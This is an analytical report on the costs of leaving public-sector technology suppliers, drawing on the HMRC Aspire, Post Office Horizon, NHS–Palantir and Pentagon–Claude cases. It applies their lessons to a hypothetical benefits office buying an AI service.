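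The benefits office could copy this on a small scale by paying two rivals $30,000 each towards their bids. Without a rival bid, its supplier could charge at least $1.8 million a year, even with the portability terms, while a rival would charge $1.6 million. The difference is $0.6 million over three years, so spending $60,000 would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of real competition by more than ten percentage points.

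HMRC came to depend heavily on the new contract, Aspire. It covered the main tax systems, desktop computers, printing, telephones, data centres and networks, and accounted for 84% of the department's IT spending, according to Agbonlahor (2014), in *NAO*. The National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014) reports that HMRC paid £7.9 billion after inflation between July 2004 and March 2014, or £813 million a year. The suppliers made about £1.2 billion in profit, roughly 15% of what HMRC paid.

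HMRC's IT service became more reliable under Aspire, whereas Indiana thought its welfare system had failed. Each full-time employee lost 2,736 working minutes (about 46 hours) in 2007–08 because IT was unavailable, but only 387 minutes, less than a working day, in 2013–14. HMRC therefore had to weigh a high price and weak control against an improving service, which made it easier to put off leaving.

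The auditors' main criticism was that HMRC had not managed the contract rigorously enough. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said a client must keep enough independent expertise to challenge its supplier. HMRC had recognised this partway through the contract and was trying to rebuild its skills, but it had to do so while renegotiating the contract and working out what technology it wanted afterwards.

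HMRC started late on replacing its Aspire IT contract. In July 2014, three years before the contract was due to end, auditors warned of serious risks to HMRC's business if the replacement programme missed its objectives (Wired-Gov, *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract*, 2014). Six months later, the Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending for the House of Commons, thought HMRC "overly complacent" about the size of the change (UK Parliament, *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract report published*, 2015). A year before the contract expired, HMRC still had much to do (Hill, *HMRC still has a way to go on replacing major Aspire IT*, 2016).

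HMRC planned to replace its Aspire contract in phases, with separate contracts for many suppliers. Accountancy Age's *HMRC lacks ‘the capability’ to deal with Aspire switchover, NAO finds* (2016) reports a £700 million budget for the programme and a completion date of 2020, three years after the original contract was due to end. HMRC expected to save about £200 million a year, or 25%.

By the formula (P − R) × T > S, those savings would cover the budget after three and a half years. The budget equalled about ten months of Aspire spending. The benefits office's invented switching cost of $1.5 million without portability terms equals about eleven months of its supplier's fees, so it is in a realistic range. The comparison is rough because a replacement programme of this kind also pays for improvements that a simple change of supplier would not need.

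The Public Accounts Committee worried that splitting the work among many suppliers would put tax collection at risk. HMRC collected £506 billion in 2013–14, and losing 0.1% of that in a botched handover would have cancelled out two and a half years of savings. A cautious, phased replacement was therefore sensible, even though it kept HMRC paying for parts of the old arrangement for longer. But phasing takes time, and HMRC would have had more time if it had kept its own experts from the start.

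### The Post Office's long wait to replace Horizon

Fujitsu supplies Horizon, the system that records sales and keeps the accounts in Post Office branches. Horizon's faults produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran those branches. The Post Office had strong reason to leave Fujitsu, but it has extended the contract repeatedly because branches cannot open without a working system and it had no replacement ready.

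In mid-2026, the Post Office still had not signed the contract to replace Horizon. On 30 June, Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported that the Post Office had again extended the standstill period, the time between choosing a winner and signing the contract, when losing bidders can object. After signing, the new supplier would still have to install its system in thousands of branches and train the people who use it.

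Better exit terms with Fujitsu would have helped a successor take over the data and understand the old system, but they could not have produced a successor. The Post Office's experience also shows that a buyer can lose months between choosing a supplier and signing the contract. If the benefits office allowed three months for such delays, it would have to decide by month 18, instead of month 21, whether to leave.

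### What NHS England could take with it

The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data that hospitals hold in separate systems, so staff can, for example, match waiting-list patients to free operating theatres. NHS England awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir in November 2023. By June 2026, 168 hospital trusts and 24 clusters of integrated care boards, which plan local services, had signed up, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026).

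The contract contains many of the terms the benefits office wants. NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes a commitment of only three years from March 2024, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. NHS England can export data at any time, and the contract sets out how to migrate data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. Palantir may not use NHS data to develop its own products, for example by training an AI model.

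NHS England owns whatever it commissions, including the products its staff build and the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things such as patients, beds and dates across the health service. Palantir owns Foundry, the commercial product it built the platform on. A replacement supplier could therefore use the NHS's data and definitions but would need to supply its own software.

In June 2026, MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee asked three outside experts how easily the NHS could leave the platform (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault where each hospital has its own deposit box and can use the vault's tools to build things. He said a hospital that moved to another vault could take what it had built but would leave some of the tools behind, and might not fully understand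 what those tools had done. When the chair asked if the NHS would learn the effect of leaving only once it left, Hennessy replied that the key protection was for the NHS to own and control its data standards.

Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, was less sure that the data model was entirely free of Palantir's intellectual property. NHS staff had supplied much of the medical knowledge, but Palantir's engineers would have fitted it to their own format. Shadbolt advised the committee to get a warranty from the supplier that the model contained nothing proprietary. The benefits office could ask for the same warranty on its prompts and search index, which would take little effort and could prevent a dispute at handover.

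Shadbolt also pointed out that Palantir had learned a lot about how the NHS works, including which questions its staff ask and which data they combine. The public had paid for that knowledge, but much of it would leave with the supplier. An ownership clause cannot transfer what engineers know but haven't written down, so the contract has to require them to document it while they still work on the service.

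Dependence also varied within the NHS. Hennessy said that places with little technology of their own had gained most from the platform and were now most at risk of lock-in. Greater Manchester had built its own system from separate components, so it could replace one without rebuilding the rest. Hennessy works for Greater Manchester, and most of the system's features serve local planners rather than hospital wards. But Hennessy's explanation is plausible, and it matches the benefits office's position after it cut 60 caseworkers.

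### Why NHS England extended the contract

*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that NHS England had the option not to extend the contract after its first three years, in March 2027. Newspapers and MPs often mislabelled this option a "break clause". NHS England had to tell the supplier by December 2026 if it would not continue. MPs understood the notice period to be 90 days.

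The UK government came under heavy pressure to leave its NHS contract with Palantir. On 3 June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named dependence on suppliers such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS as a barrier to digital government, and called ministers "worryingly comfortable" with it. The committee recommended ending the contract in 2027 and either building a replacement in-house or buying one from a British company, according to Local Government Lawyer. Days later, ministers were conducting a full review of the contract, BNN Bloomberg's *UK reviewing Palantir’s NHS contract amid pressure to use break clause* (2026) reports.

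In October the government agreed to develop a strategy for ending lock-in across the public sector, but it would neither promise to end the Palantir contract nor rule out doing so (UK Parliament, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026).

On 16 November 2026, UK ministers announced that they would extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years and end it in 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the tender for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Health minister James Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The new tender will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign companies may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir would be one of them.

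Time was the main practical obstacle. *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a review had concluded the NHS could not practically replace Palantir within four months. That conclusion was probably right by November, but it reflects how long ministers had waited. In June, experts had disagreed about whether there was still time. Hennessy thought there was, if the NHS defined clearly what it wanted, while Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, expected the timetable to be challenging. Hennessy agreed with an MP that an early decision would help companies and hospitals prepare. Digital Health's *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir’s role in the NHS* gave early autumn as the latest date for deciding on a replacement.

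Even June would have been late by the government's estimate. If a tender takes 18 months, NHS England would have had to start one by September 2025, 18 months after the contract began, to have a winner by March 2027. That schedule would have left no time to move any hospitals. To use a three-year break point, a buyer would need to start preparing to leave about halfway through the three years.

NHS England would also have had little evidence for a decision that early. It did not hire an Imperial College team to evaluate the platform until February 2026, and the final report is due in 2029. Scobie told MPs that without such a study it was hard to separate the platform's benefits from improvements that would have happened anyway. NHS England therefore had to decide without knowing one term in the switching formula, how much better or worse a rival would be. The benefits office could avoid this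 problem by recording how many claims its caseworkers handle, and how accurately, before it installs the AI.

### Whether the extension was necessary

Hegarty works for Foxglove, a group that campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, and argues that ministers did not need to replace the company by March 2027. Schedule 8.5 of the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. In the June answer, the minister confirmed that this schedule governs the exit but did not mention how long the support lasts.

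Twenty-four months from March 2027 is March 2029, when the extended contract will end. On this reading, ministers could have announced the end of the contract and still kept the service running for just as long. The right would have worked much like the 24-month period in the Cabinet Office's exit schedule.

This is a good argument, but there are reasons to prefer an extension. Support after termination is the last help the buyer is guaranteed. If NHS England had started using it in 2027 and the tender had then run late, it might have reached March 2029 with no supplier and no further right to help. Extending the contract first keeps the 24 months of support in reserve, so NHS England could call on Palantir until March 2031 if necessary. Termination would have had the advantage of committing the government to leaving. Foxglove describes the promise to find a new supplier as only words so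 far, and says the extension looks like the lock-in it had warned about (Hegarty, 2026, *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*).

The reserve may well be needed. A tender that starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months will finish in January 2029, two months before the contract ends. One that starts in October will finish just as the contract ends, and one that starts in December more than two months afterwards. Unless the 18 months include the handover, a successor will have almost no time to move the hospitals. *WIN* (2026), by Good Law Project, which also campaigns against Palantir, says the transition process will begin in January. NHS England could make the later handover much shorter by using the first half of 2027 to document the platform and test exports.

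Its other plans could make leaving harder. Martin Wrigley, an MP, told the June hearing that NHS planning guidance calls for all hospital, community and mental health providers to use the platform's core products by 2028–29. Hennessy doubted they would meet that date, partly because local organisations did not know what adopting the platform would cost them. But every hospital that joins before March 2029 will add workflows for a successor to rebuild and staff for it to retrain. NHS England could reduce this work by requiring new users to record how their workflows operate, and by avoiding features that only Foundry can run.

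Staffing is a further risk. NHS England lists its in-house data engineers among its protections against lock-in, and says its own staff build and maintain many of the national products. Yet Hennessy told MPs that NHS reforms had led people with such skills to take voluntary redundancy, and that the service had needed them. Hennessy added that the service relied too much on its suppliers' skills because it had failed to develop enough staff. These accounts can both be true if the central team is growing while local teams shrink, in which case the national parts of the platform would be easier to move than the hospitals' own.

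The contract cost up to £330 million over seven years, an average of £47 million a year, so two more years at that rate would cost about £94 million. The NHS will get a working service for that money, so waiting costs it only what it could have saved, or spent better, with another supplier. Nobody can calculate that amount until the rivals have bid.

A two-year extension with a fixed end date was reasonable given ministers' situation in November, but they could have avoided it by making a decision in 2025. The contract let them leave and gave them useful rights over the data, but it did not require NHS England to start looking for a successor on time.

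### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon faced a much shorter deadline when it ordered the removal of Claude in March 2026, with a six-month phase-out. Many Pentagon users reached the model through Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud, so removing it affected several companies' products. M-25-22, the White House memo on lock-in, would not have covered many of these systems because it excludes national security systems.

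Removing a model involves three jobs that take very different amounts of time:

- **Replacing the model.** If the software can already connect to several models, an engineer may need only hours to select another. Adjusting the prompts and repeating the tests can take weeks or months.
- **Recertifying the system.** A military system needs security approval before it can handle classified information, and a new model may require officials to repeat some of that work. More engineers cannot do much to shorten the queue.
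- **Retraining users.** Analysts who know what Claude tends to miss have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement, and they have to keep working while they do so.

One executive at a defence contractor estimated that the replacement would take 12 to 18 months, but this is not an official timetable. The estimate could be right for a classified system with many connections and far too long for a chatbot that drafts emails. The six months is the period the Pentagon ordered, so it doesn't show how long the work needed either.

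Contract terms can speed up the first of these jobs by giving the buyer its prompts and tests and the right to use another model. They do little for the other two, as the benefits office's own estimate of its switching cost illustrates. A buyer with strict security rules can save more time by having a second model approved in advance than by negotiating better contract wording.

The Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot off Claude after the government's ban, but by late November agencies could buy Claude through the General Services Administration again. An agency that had deleted its Claude prompts and test results in the spring would have had to recreate them to return. After a ban, a public body should securely archive its old configuration if the order allows it, because a government can reverse a ban faster than staff can rebuild a system.

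The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

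A public body can normally choose not to renew a contract without giving a court its reasons. Declaring a supplier a security risk is a more serious step, and the supplier can challenge it. An agency may then have to plan for two outcomes, since it must obey the order but cannot be sure the order will last. The benefits office would be safer using its own right to terminate for convenience, which does not require it to prove anything about the supplier.

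### What helped the successful moves

The Inland Revenue's change of supplier in 2004 probably went well partly because another company was ready to do the work and the department helped pay for the bids and the transition. But the department still depended on one dominant supplier, and ten years later auditors were warning that the new contract, Aspire, would be difficult to leave. A public body that wants to stay free to change suppliers has to divide the work or keep its own experts, even after a smooth handover.

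The International Criminal Court's move from Microsoft Office to openDesk was quicker. The threat of sanctions gave the court a strong reason to act, an open-source alternative already existed, and other programs can open most ordinary documents. The court had no such easy substitute for its specialised evidence software, so it could leave Microsoft within months and still be tied to another supplier.

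Splitting a service into replaceable parts therefore seems to help, as Hennessy also found in Greater Manchester. HMRC chose that approach to replace Aspire, though the Public Accounts Committee rightly warned that it creates new risks. Someone has to make the parts work together, and when a service fails, each supplier may blame another. At the benefits office, one company could supply the model, a second could run the search index and a third could connect both to the case files. The office would then need at least one engineer of its own to find out which part had failed. At $150,000 a year, that engineer would cost $450,000 over three years, which is more than the office would save if dividing the service cut its switching costs by only $400,000 over the same period. A small buyer is probably better off with a single integrator that uses documented, replaceable components.

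### The limits of a few famous cases

Journalists and parliamentary committees paid attention to these moves because they were expensive, late or controversial. An office that changes suppliers smoothly rarely makes the news. Suppose 100 public bodies change AI suppliers in a year and 90 have no serious trouble. If newspapers cover eight of the ten failures and two of the successes, 80% of the reported cases will be failures, although the true failure rate is 10%.

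The cases are also unusually large. HMRC spent more on Aspire in a day than the benefits office pays its supplier in a year. A small contract has fewer connections to rebuild and attracts less political interest, which should make leaving easier. But a small office has fewer specialists, and other suppliers have less reason to bid for its work.

Much of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome. Foxglove and Good Law Project want Palantir out of the NHS, while NHS England wrote the account of its own contract's safeguards. The National Audit Office is more independent, but its reports on Aspire date from before the replacement was due to finish, so they cover the risks of leaving better than the results. The outcomes for Horizon, the NHS platform and Claude were still unsettled in 2026.

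These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. To find that out, governments would need to record every AI contract that ends, including those nobody complains about, and note whether the supplier changed, how long the move took and what it cost.
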